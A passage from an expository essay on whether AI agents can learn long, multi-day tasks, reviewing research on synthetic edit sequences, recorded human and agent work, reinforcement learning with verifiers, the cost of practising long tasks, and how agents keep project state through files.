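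The trajectories also average only about 12,000 tokens, 2% of the 630,000 estimated earlier for an eight-hour task. The team wanted to restore debugging as well as planning, but the simulation contains no errors to debug, because the software swaps in the real code whenever a sub-agent writes a file.

### Gains without a teacher, and gains without a process

LintSeq is a simpler method that doesn't need a model to generate the process. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, turned finished programs into sequences of edits with a linter, a tool that checks code for mistakes such as undefined names. LintSeq deletes a random line from the program, then deletes any lines where the linter finds new errors as a result, and repeats this until nothing remains. Reversing the deletions gives a series of insertions that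 build the program from an empty file. If one line of the reminder program sets the user's time zone and three others use it, deleting the first removes all four, so they are added in the same edit in the training data.

The team trained six small models on about 89,000 programs, either whole or as edits, for the same number of steps. For the four larger models, with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, training on edits raised the average score by 2.3 points on HumanEval and by 3.1 points on DS-1000, a test of data analysis. To test whether the order of the edits mattered, the team also trained the two smallest models on programs split at random, without the linter. Their HumanEval scores were about 30% lower than with LintSeq, for instance 6.0% rather than 8.4%.

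These controls rule out a stronger teacher and extra training, so the improvement must come from how Piterbarg and colleagues arranged the code. But no programmer wrote the code in that order. The programs averaged fewer than four edits each, and because the method only inserts lines, a model trained only on these edits can't learn to delete a line. LintSeq is good evidence that building up code in sensible pieces helps models write short programs, but it has little to do with managing a project.

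Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, provide a useful comparison with text that adds no process at all. They had 200 million tokens of web pages and a model of 300 million parameters, and they used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, to add text in three ways:

- It reworded each page 32 times, and the team mixed the versions in with the rest of the data.
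- The team joined all the versions of a page, including the original, into one long document.
- The larger model inserted 32 passages of reasoning into the page, each explaining how the next part follows from the part before. This makes the average document about 15,000 tokens long.

They measured how much more real text a model without these additions would need to predict web pages equally well. Rewording was equivalent to 1.48 times as much real text, joining the versions to 1.64 times, and inserting reasoning to 1.80 times. More than half of the benefit therefore came from rewording alone, which adds no information about how anyone wrote the page. Both kinds of long document also helped the model predict long computer science papers, and reasoning again helped more.

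Kim and colleagues controlled for extra computation by letting the plain model repeat its data for as long as that improved it. They also repeated the test with a model five times as large. The additions helped this more capable student more, whereas they should have helped it less if they worked only by passing on a stronger model's knowledge. The larger student was still much smaller than its teacher, so this result reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

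| Method | Control for extra training | Control for a stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Latent thoughts | Same limit on training tokens | Paraphrases by the same teacher, then the model's own thoughts |
| Rebuilt software projects | Same share of the training tokens | None |
| LintSeq | Same number of training steps | No model writes the edits |
| Long synthetic documents | Plain model repeats its data for as long as that helps | Rewordings by the same teacher, and a larger student |

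### Dead ends

None of the four methods is designed to include failed attempts. GPT-4o-mini's instructions were to supply missing background and reasoning, and the results read like a patient teacher's explanation. For the reminder program, GPT-4o-mini would probably explain why clock changes cause late reminders without mentioning the mail server. A model could learn a lot about computing from that explanation, but little about how to notice that the mail server theory is wrong.

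In principle, a developer could ask for made-up mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues did something similar with the Countdown puzzles. Their invented solutions, full of checking and backtracking, helped Llama even when they ended in a wrong answer, so training examples can be useful without being true histories. But a writer who already knows the answer will find it hard to make realistic mistakes. An invented programmer may suspect the mail server and drop the idea after one convenient test, whereas the real one spent days on inconclusive tests. A model could learn from such examples to give up theories too easily, or to expect clear evidence that real projects seldom provide.

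The finished product can't settle what really happened, because many different weeks of work could end in the same 300 lines of code.

### Recordings of players and programmers

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) was an early OpenAI test of learning from recordings, using the building game Minecraft. The web has a huge number of videos of people playing it, but a video does not show which keys the player pressed. The researchers paid people to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse input, collecting 1,962 hours of recordings. They trained a model on these logs to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. If a block of wood breaks off a tree, for example, the player must have been holding down the attack button. On recordings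 it had not trained on, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

The team then used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, and trained a second model to predict each action from earlier frames only. Inferring thoughts from text is the same idea, except that nobody can check the inferred thoughts behind a web page against the real ones, as Baker and colleagues could with key presses.

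The hardest test was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to gather the materials and make the tools in the right order. The team used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item along the way, on models with different starting points:

- A model that had seen no videos never learned to collect wood reliably, which is normally the first step.
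- A model that had trained on the videos got as far as mining iron ore and making a furnace.
- A model with extra training on videos of the opening minutes made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal.

This is probably the cleanest evidence that records of process can make a long sequence of steps learnable. No stronger model supplied the answers, and the same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing without the recordings. The result also answers an objection in *Process vs. Product*, that a model which learns by watching people will be limited to human skill. The best model started from imitation, improved through trial and error, and made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of its games, compared with 57% for people.

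Minecraft is a favourable case, however. Everything that matters happens on the screen, the game is the same for everyone, and 24,000 actions take only 20 minutes because the models act 20 times a second. The models also needed a lot of video. They made a crafting table, an early step, only after training on more than 5,000 hours of it, and stone tools only with the full collection and some further training. Office work is far more varied than Minecraft, and there are far fewer public videos of it.

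Google already had detailed records of how its programmers worked, because its systems had logged their edits, builds and code reviews for decades. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes DIDACT, a method for training models on these logs. Each training example contains the state of the code, an intent such as a reviewer's comment or an error message, and the action the programmer took in response.

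In one of their examples, a programmer deletes an input from a function, but the function's description still mentions it. A model that sees only the file can't tell whether the programmer removed the input on purpose or by mistake, and the two cases need opposite fixes. When the model could also see the recent edits, it correctly removed the input from the description too. When the team gave the model an empty file and asked for one edit after another, it first wrote a basic working program and then added features, much as a person would.

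Google used DIDACT to build three internal tools, including one that repairs failed builds, and Maniatis and Tarlow report enthusiastic feedback from thousands of programmers. They do not compare the model with one trained on the same code without its history, so it is hard to say how much the logs contributed. Google evidently found the logs worth keeping, since a later Google Research post, *AI in software engineering at Google*, describes using them with newer models. The data it lists even include copied and pasted code and the fixes that code needed.

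Newman admired DIDACT but pointed out in *Process vs. Product* that it had no record of a programmer leaning back to think for five minutes, taking notes or looking something up. The essay describes the model as receiving only edits, which is not quite right, because the logs also included build errors and reviewers' comments. But Newman is right about silent thought, which is missing from every recording of behaviour. On the Wednesday of the reminder project, a log would show the programmer adding lines that print the time and then removing them, but not what the programmer hoped to learn.

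Each approach could make up for the other's main weakness. If a model inferred the thoughts between the recorded actions of real people, the dead ends would be real, and the model would have to guess only the reasons for them. Guessing would also be easier, because the actions before and after would limit what the person could have been thinking, much as the later frames of a Minecraft video limit which key the player could have pressed. None of the studies above tried this with records of office work.

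### What companies have collected

By 2026, AI companies were looking for records of work well beyond programming. In January, WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from current and past jobs through the data company Handshake AI. Hills writes in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples to Benchmark AI* that each submission had two parts: the original request from a manager or client and the work the person delivered. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* notes that OpenAI also provided a tool for removing private information.

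These uploads contain work that rarely appears on the web, but they are still mostly finished products. A consultant's slides with the client's request attached show what someone wanted and what a good answer looks like, but not the versions the consultant threw away. The uploads are better suited to setting tasks and judging the results, which is the purpose Hills gives for them. Outlook Business also mentions training.

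Meta went much further towards recording the process. In April 2026, it told staff that it would install software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Roytburg (2026) reported the plan in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, drawing on a Reuters story. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered more than 200 apps and websites, according to TechSpot. A spokesperson told LeadDev that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as clicking buttons and navigating menus (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026).

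Those examples are single steps, which a model must get right before it can do any office task. But software that runs all day would also capture how people put the steps together, including documents they start and then abandon. A thousand employees working eight hours a day would produce 72,000 hours of recordings in nine days, slightly more than all the Minecraft video that OpenAI used.

Meta had difficulty getting workers to accept the program. More than 1,500 signed a petition against it, and by early June Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month Meta paused the program because it had made sensitive data visible to the whole company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). In September,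 Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended. The pauses and exemptions would also have affected the data, since people are likely to switch off a recorder when they are stuck or embarrassed, and the web lacks records of those moments.

AI companies can get recordings more easily from people who already use their tools. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats and coding sessions of users who allowed it. A coding session can last for hours, and it contains failed tests, changes of plan and the user's complaints. People also write down more of their thinking than they would alone, because they have to tell the agent what they want. But the agent does most of the work in such a session, so the recording mostly shows how the model works.

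## Learning from agents' own attempts

A recording of an agent at work is also a process record, even though no person did the work. It contains the agent's searches, failed tests and changes of plan, and developers can produce more whenever they have spare computing power. Premise 5 of the argument, that nothing else supplies what human text leaves out, therefore depends on how much models can learn from such attempts. Developers can train a model to predict the recordings, as with any other text. They can also let the model practise and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely.

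### Training on recorded attempts

*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a January report on an open model for programming, starts from nearly the same diagnosis as Newman's essay. A pull request shows which files a programmer changed. It does not show how the programmer found those files, what they read before editing, or how a failed test shaped the next edit, and an agent has to do all of these things. The report calls this a distribution mismatch between static code and agent work. The team tried to correct it during mid-training with two kinds of trajectory:

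- "Contextually native" trajectories are reconstructions from millions of pull requests. Each one puts the problem report, the files that needed changing and the programmer's edits, in order, into a single document. A Qwen model adds a summary and expands terse commit messages such as "fix". They total 68.6 billion tokens.
- "Environmentally native" trajectories are recordings. GLM-4.6, an existing model, worked as an agent on tasks made from real pull requests, with up to four attempts at each. It could run the project's own tests and see the results. These come to 3.1 billion tokens from about 74,000 attempts.

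The reconstructions have the familiar weakness that their searches never go wrong, because each one "finds" exactly the files the programmer later changed. The recordings do contain dead ends. Three quarters of the attempts ended with failing tests, and the team kept those attempts for mid-training.

The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved after different training. The last two columns differ in whether the team did the final tuning on a public set of trajectories called SWE-smith or on recordings of GLM-4.6's successful attempts. Kimi-Dev is an earlier open recipe in which a model practiced finding files and editing them as separate exercises, using about 150 billion tokens.

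| Mid-training | Tuned on SWE-smith | Tuned on successful recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-Dev | about 46% | 56.2% (after reinforcement learning as well) |
| Reconstructions | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| Reconstructions and recordings | not tested | 58.5% |

Mid-training added 8.4 points before the weaker tuning but only 1.9 points, or about ten of the 500 problems, before the stronger one. The biggest improvement came from the recordings used for final tuning. Without any mid-training, 0.7 billion tokens of them raised the score from 38.0% to 56.6%, although SWE-smith is a smaller set and mostly comes from a different model. Mid-training on 41.9 billion tokens of reconstructed Python pull requests, followed by the stronger tuning, gave 56.5%, no better than skipping mid-training.

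Singhal and colleagues isolated the effect of trajectories more cleanly. About 65% of their mid-training mix was natural software records, 10% was agent trajectories from the NVIDIA collection described earlier, and most of the rest was text from pretraining. They mid-trained a Nemotron model for 100 billion tokens, once with the trajectories and once without, then tuned both versions identically. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 59.7% with no mid-training, 60.5% with natural records only and 63.5% with records and trajectories. The trajectories, a tenth of the mix, therefore produced 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise.

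They also found that a model should learn from the agent's actions and not from the output of its tools. When the model had to predict that output too, its score fell from 37.8% to 27.5%. On DeepSWE, a harder test of long programming tasks, the full recipe raised a larger model's score from 11.7% to 15.7%.

Most of these recordings show agents working inside an existing project, but in *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,001 attempts by a model called GLM-5.2 to build whole programs. The agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The attempts average 182 turns and 177,000 tokens, more than a quarter of the 630,000 tokens estimated earlier for an eight-hour task.

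Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on these attempts raised the average share of hidden tests it passed on ProgramBench, a benchmark of the same kind, from 38.0% to 49.5%. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are different, its score rose from 1.8% to 15.9%. More relevant to the argument, the share of its steps to recover from a failure that were immediately followed by a code edit rose from 32% to 49%. The base models described earlier were also weak at editing after a failure, since they could run tests but seldom made a valid edit when one failed.

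Chen and colleagues removed some mistakes even from the agents' own attempts. They deleted malformed tool calls and had GLM-5.2 rewrite later reasoning that referred to them. They kept real bugs, and 63% of the attempts show the agent fixing one.

Finished code may also teach more about agent work than the argument implies. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, point out that code often calls a function and uses the value it returns, much as an agent calls a tool and uses the reply. They hid functions in ordinary code and trained models to fill them in from the surrounding code. This raised later scores on SWE-bench Verified by about three points, although the mid-training included no agent trajectories. The examples also included reasoning written by Gemini 3 Flash, so the code was not the only new material.

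Nearly all of this process came from a more capable model. MindForge's student still passed fewer tests than its teacher, 49.5% against 64.6%. Recordings can transfer the skill of working through a task from one model to another, but the first model with that skill must have learned it some other way.

### One round of practice

Reinforcement learning with a verifier lets a model learn without such a teacher. Suppose the model is given the reminder program as it stood on Monday, along with a complaint that some reminders arrive late. The verifier is a hidden test that creates an appointment just after a clock change and checks when the reminder goes out.

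1. The model makes several attempts at the task, say eight. It picks tokens at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a score of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two attempts pass.
3. The training software compares each score with the others. In a widely used method called GRPO, attempt i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

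where r_i is its score, r̄ is the average score of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Here r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

4. An update to the model's parameters makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The next round starts from the updated model.

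In one of the two successful attempts, the agent might start with the theory that the mail server is causing the late reminders. It then tests the server, finds that messages go out on time, and looks for something else the late reminders have in common. The update makes that whole sequence more likely, including the decision to drop the theory. No document on the web contains this sequence, because the model made the mistake itself and the evidence came from a computer's response to it. As with DAgger, the model trains on situations that its own errors create, but no expert has to say what it should have done.

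The score applies to the whole attempt, so training also makes pointless steps in a successful attempt more likely. Comparing successes with failures limits this problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) showed this using puzzles in which software can check every step. A model that only imitated its own successful attempts picked up many invalid steps that happened to appear in them. GRPO, which compares successes with failures, kept such steps rare because they were also common in the failures.

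DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of training famous. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the model's reasoning habits as arising from this practice without being programmed. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples at the start of training, partly to make the reasoning easier to read.

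The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason this training became central to o1, R1 and similar models. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can develop a long working process from scores alone. But its problems were exam-length. Its base model also already corrected itself occasionally, so the training may have strengthened existing habits without creating new ones.

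### Whether practice adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of solving the problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches something new, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts.

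On tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution, and programs that pass every test are hard to write by chance.

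They concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach but less likely to find some rarer ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's reasoning raised scores however many attempts the model was given. If the same is true of long tasks, much of the argument from missing records still holds. Practice could bring out only the process that earlier training had supplied, so gaps in the text would limit what a model could learn.

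Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit might come from a lack of multi-turn interaction with an environment. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with an agent that could search a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. On mathematics problems without tools, both solved 84.

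Five questions gained and one lost could easily be chance. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate solutions to the same training questions, and it solved only 73. These solutions came from the dataset's answer key, so they presumably contained no wrong turns. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for knowledge, also reports higher scores at every number of attempts and solutions to problems that the agent had never solved before.

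The most useful evidence about recovery comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). On four kinds of interactive task, agents trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models even when both had many attempts. To find out why, the team compared a small model with its trained version on a programming task and FrozenLake, a game about crossing an icy grid. They put both versions in the same situations and scored their next actions. The table shows the share of situations in which the trained model did better, and how often each version finished the task after an error.

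| Measure | Programming | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model acts better, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model finishes after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model finishes after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Practice made the model better at recovering from errors and at the later stages of a task, but it did not improve the typical action. Its advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the agent had only a few turns and so little room to fix mistakes. Practice therefore improved the skill that, according to the argument, web text fails to teach. However, Zhu and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, and their tasks were much shorter than a day's work.

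The length of a task also makes it harder to distinguish strengthening an old ability from adding a new one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and practice raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%. Practice has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but its success rate on the whole task rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. Even with 256 attempts, the base model would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding once. Yue and colleagues could therefore be right about single steps, and practice could still make long tasks possible for the first time.

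On puzzles that Abdulsalam and colleagues designed, reinforcement learning did more than make the model more reliable. The model first learned to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The harder puzzles needed more steps than it had room to write, so it had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The base model solved none of the 32 hardest puzzles in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved puzzles this hard within 16 attempts, mostly by reusing valid shortcuts. But this depended on the model having already learned to chain the simple rules together during pretraining.

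Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a sensible way to reconcile these findings. What reinforcement learning can do depends on whether the base model can carry out the single steps, and on whether it ever completes the whole task by itself:

- If it can do both, practice makes its successes more frequent.
- If it can do the steps but never puts them all together, practice may fail for lack of a single success to reward. A few examples of complete solutions can get it started.
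- If it cannot do the steps, it needs other training first.

In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could do every step reliably still learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they had seen examples of the steps combined. This is because each attempt's advantage depends on how its score compares with the average, so if all eight attempts at the reminder program fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the round. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by choosing 20 mathematics problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve and showing it a teacher's solutions before it practised. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a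 point.

Preparation during mid-training helps too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks, with the same amount of computation. This fits the Countdown experiments, in which a small amount of text rich in checking and backtracking made later practice far more effective.

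On this evidence, human text only has to teach a model enough about single steps, and about combining them, for some attempts to succeed. This is a much weaker requirement than a record of how people do long tasks from start to finish, which the argument assumes is necessary. Developers can meet part of the weaker requirement with a modest number of examples, but it gets harder to meet as tasks get longer.

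### Why long tasks are harder to practise

The previous estimate for agent work was one tool call a minute and 1,300 tokens per call. At that rate, a task that takes a person ten minutes uses 13,000 tokens per attempt, and one that takes ten hours uses 780,000. The table shows what a developer gets from a million tokens of practice, assuming the model succeeds on half of its attempts at the short task and 1% at the long one.

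| | 10-minute task | 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 13,000 | 780,000 |
| Scores per million tokens | 77 | 1.3 |
| Assumed success rate | 50% | 1% |
| Successes per million tokens | 38 | 0.013 |
| Information in the scores, per million tokens | 77 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Chance that all eight attempts in a group fail | 0.4% | 92% |

Length alone makes scores 60 times as rare. The lower success rate makes successes 3,000 times as rare, so the developer pays for about 78 million tokens to see one. The information in a score also falls when the result is predictable. For a success rate p, a pass-or-fail score carries

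−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that practice on the hardest tasks models could then do would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens. Pretraining provides roughly a million times as much for the same computation. Ord also cites Newman's point that learning one bit per month from month-long projects is slow progress.

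The comparison probably makes practice look worse than it is. Many of the bits in pretraining concern spelling, names and turns of phrase, while a bit that records whether a plan worked may be much more useful. Developers can also get more than one bit from a long attempt. ProgramBench, for example, measures the share of tests that a program passes, which can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Developers can also start the model partway through a solution, so that the end of a long task becomes a short task.

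*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that practice can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows, provided the feedback is frequent and correct. Correct feedback on single steps is hard to get in real work, because nobody knows the exact value of a step such as testing a mail server. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every move in FrozenLake, and rewarding good moves there helped considerably, especially when the agent had few turns. On a test of tool use where exact values were not available, methods that tried to judge single steps did no better than GRPO when turns were limited.

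Each attempt also costs more, partly because the agent has to process its growing history at every step. After the MindForge training, the model used an average of 58 million tokens per ProgramBench task, compared with 10 million before. This total must count the same text many times, since the longest prompt in a task averaged only 262,000 tokens. Software can store and reuse much of the repeated computation, and prices are falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that better hardware and software reduce the cost per token, and that newer models often need fewer tokens to reach the same result. These savings make each task cheaper to practise, but developers can spend them on longer tasks.

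The supply of tasks may be a more lasting constraint. Chen and colleagues mention a collection of more than 800,000 environments for practising software work, mostly changing existing code. For whole programs, they started with 2,235 projects, could turn only 1,002 into working environments, and collected attempts at 562 of those. They kept every attempt that finished and produced a program that could run, rather than using tests to select the good ones, because there was no clear threshold for success. Success will be even harder to define for a business plan or a novel, which, unlike these programs, has no working original to compare it with.

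### Practice and the faster growth since 2024

Reinforcement learning is the most popular explanation for the faster growth in METR's time horizons. Growth sped up around the time o1 appeared, and the gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, both of which fit this explanation. The finding that practice helps agents recover from errors and complete the later stages of a task also suggests how reinforcement learning could lengthen horizons in particular.

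Reinforcement learning is probably the largest single cause of the acceleration, but its share is unknown because developers made other changes over the same period. They also gave models longer contexts and better tools, trained them on more agent trajectories, and let them write far more before answering. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, because models learned to make good use of long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. A clean test would compare copies of one base model after different amounts of practice, but METR's chart contains no such comparison.

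The argument that the effect will fade is based on computing costs. *METR Time Horizons* argues that developers could multiply reinforcement learning many times without spending much more overall while it was a small part of training, but can't once it takes up a large share of the budget. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate how much was left to gain. Letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers produced about the same improvement as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

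*How Well Does RL Scale?*, a forum version of the essay, extends the estimate to whole generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining. A similar gain would take roughly 1,000 times as much computation when the model answers. It would take a millionfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning, which needs about twice as many factors of ten as answering does.

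Such numbers suggest that developers cannot rely on simply adding more practice. But the estimate comes mainly from o1 and o3, and it assumes the method stays the same. Better mid-training, better-chosen tasks and a few examples of complete solutions let a model learn more from the same amount of practice. The low information in each score is also less decisive than it seems. If practice were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, it would start from a worse position, but each tenfold increase would still help just as much.

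The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. But early that year, a comment on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3. That could mean that, with practice, the length of tasks models can sometimes complete was growing faster than the length they can complete reliably. However, the 80% figures are not independent measurements, so they are weak evidence for a separate trend.

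The effect could still fade in 2027, when developers may have less room to increase practice faster than their total computing power. If growth then returned to its earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, models would take about 14 months, rather than seven, to go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a month of work.

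## Keeping track of a project over days

Practice can improve an agent's next decision, but a good decision on the fourth day of a project also depends on what happened on the first three. The agent has to know what it has tried, what is true now and what remains to be done. This knowledge is the state of the project, and state-tracking is the skill of keeping it correct as the project changes. By Thursday in the reminder project, for example, the programmer knows that the mail server is probably not to blame, that the temporary lines that printed the time are gone, and that some reminders still arrive late.

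Knowing what has failed, and why, can matter as much as knowing what works. In 1993 a reviewer found a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for over 350 years. According to Anthropic, Wiles spent a year on the gap and was close to giving up before he realised that a method he had discarded could close it. A note that the method had failed, without the reason, would have been little help.

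Short tasks also require some state-tracking, as the running totals in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed. Over several days, however, the full history no longer fits in the model's context window, so the agent must choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter, a choice that exams seldom require.

### How agents keep a record

An agent's first record is its context window, which holds its instructions, its own text and the output of its tools. At the earlier estimate of 630,000 tokens for an eight-hour task, even a million-token window fills up on the second day. Many scaffolds then have the model summarise the older text and replace it with the summary. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a 9.17-day run with hundreds of these compressions. A detail that exists only in the summary is unlikely to last that long. If each rewrite keeps it 99% of the time,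 its chance of surviving 200 rewrites is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Notes in files avoid this loss, because the agent can reread the original wording. The 9.17-day run was part of FormaTheoria, a Tsinghua University project that translates mathematical literature into Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. FormaTheoria keeps a map that breaks each large goal into supporting theorems and lists failed approaches so that agents don't try them again. One of its proofs links 30,298 statements in chains up to 458 long, far more than a summary could hold.

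Agents do not always make good use of what they have tried. In slides about translating 26 textbooks into Lean, Meta (2026) lists two common failures. In a "frontal assault", an agent tries the same proof strategy over and over. In an "infrastructure panic", it gives up as soon as it finds that some of the theory it needs is missing. Better notes might prevent some of the repetition, but an agent may also repeat itself because it has no other strategy to try.

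A task list records what remains. If several agents can read and edit the list, they can also share the work. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, documents a scaffold of this kind. Over two weeks in early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions for a processor. The goal was a compiler that could build Linux, a widely used operating system. Each agent worked as follows:

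1. A loop starts a new session in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment, with a copy of the shared code. The agent remembers nothing from earlier sessions.
2. The agent reads the progress files that earlier sessions left and picks a small piece of work, usually the most obvious one.
3. It claims the piece by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same piece, Git makes the second choose another.
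4. It writes code and runs the tests, which print a few lines and save the details in a log that it can search.
5. It merges its changes with those of the other agents, uploads them and deletes its claim.
6. When the session ends, the loop starts another.

The agents wrote 140 million tokens in nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 70,000 per session, so the record of the project had to be kept in files. The code and test results show its current state, while the failing tests and the claims show what remains. The scaffold relies on the agents' notes for what they have already tried. Carlini told them to keep the progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug would often write a list of failed approaches. But no test checks whether such a list is complete, so an agent's project can lack a full record of failed attempts, as a programmer's published code does.

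Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. They had to print very little, because useless output takes up the context window. The agents also could not keep track of time and would run tests for hours, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them.

### Whether a year's work is many shorter tasks

If agents can hand work to each other through files, a very long project might not need any agent that can do very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, argued in March 2026 that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Three people could not usefully split an hour of debugging by taking the error message from a failed test, the print statement and the line to change, because each step depends on all the steps before it. A day's work, such as a simple browser game, divides a little better, but the parts still affect each other, as when the rules of the game depend on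 how the graphics work. A month's work can benefit from a design document and separate assignments, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always has milestones and several people working in parallel.

Few tasks therefore take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Cotra suggests that most large software projects may be sets of tasks that take a few weeks each, just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and with good records none would have to understand the whole project. A mathematician's year-long struggle with one hard conjecture may be an exception.

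Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Even teams that carefully track their goals benefit a lot from people who understand the whole project, and it might take two months to divide a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding. Two working months are over 300 hours, so agents limited to 80-hour tasks could do every piece of such a project but not plan it. But agents are cheap and patient enough to document their work far more thoroughly than people do, and Cotra expects the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

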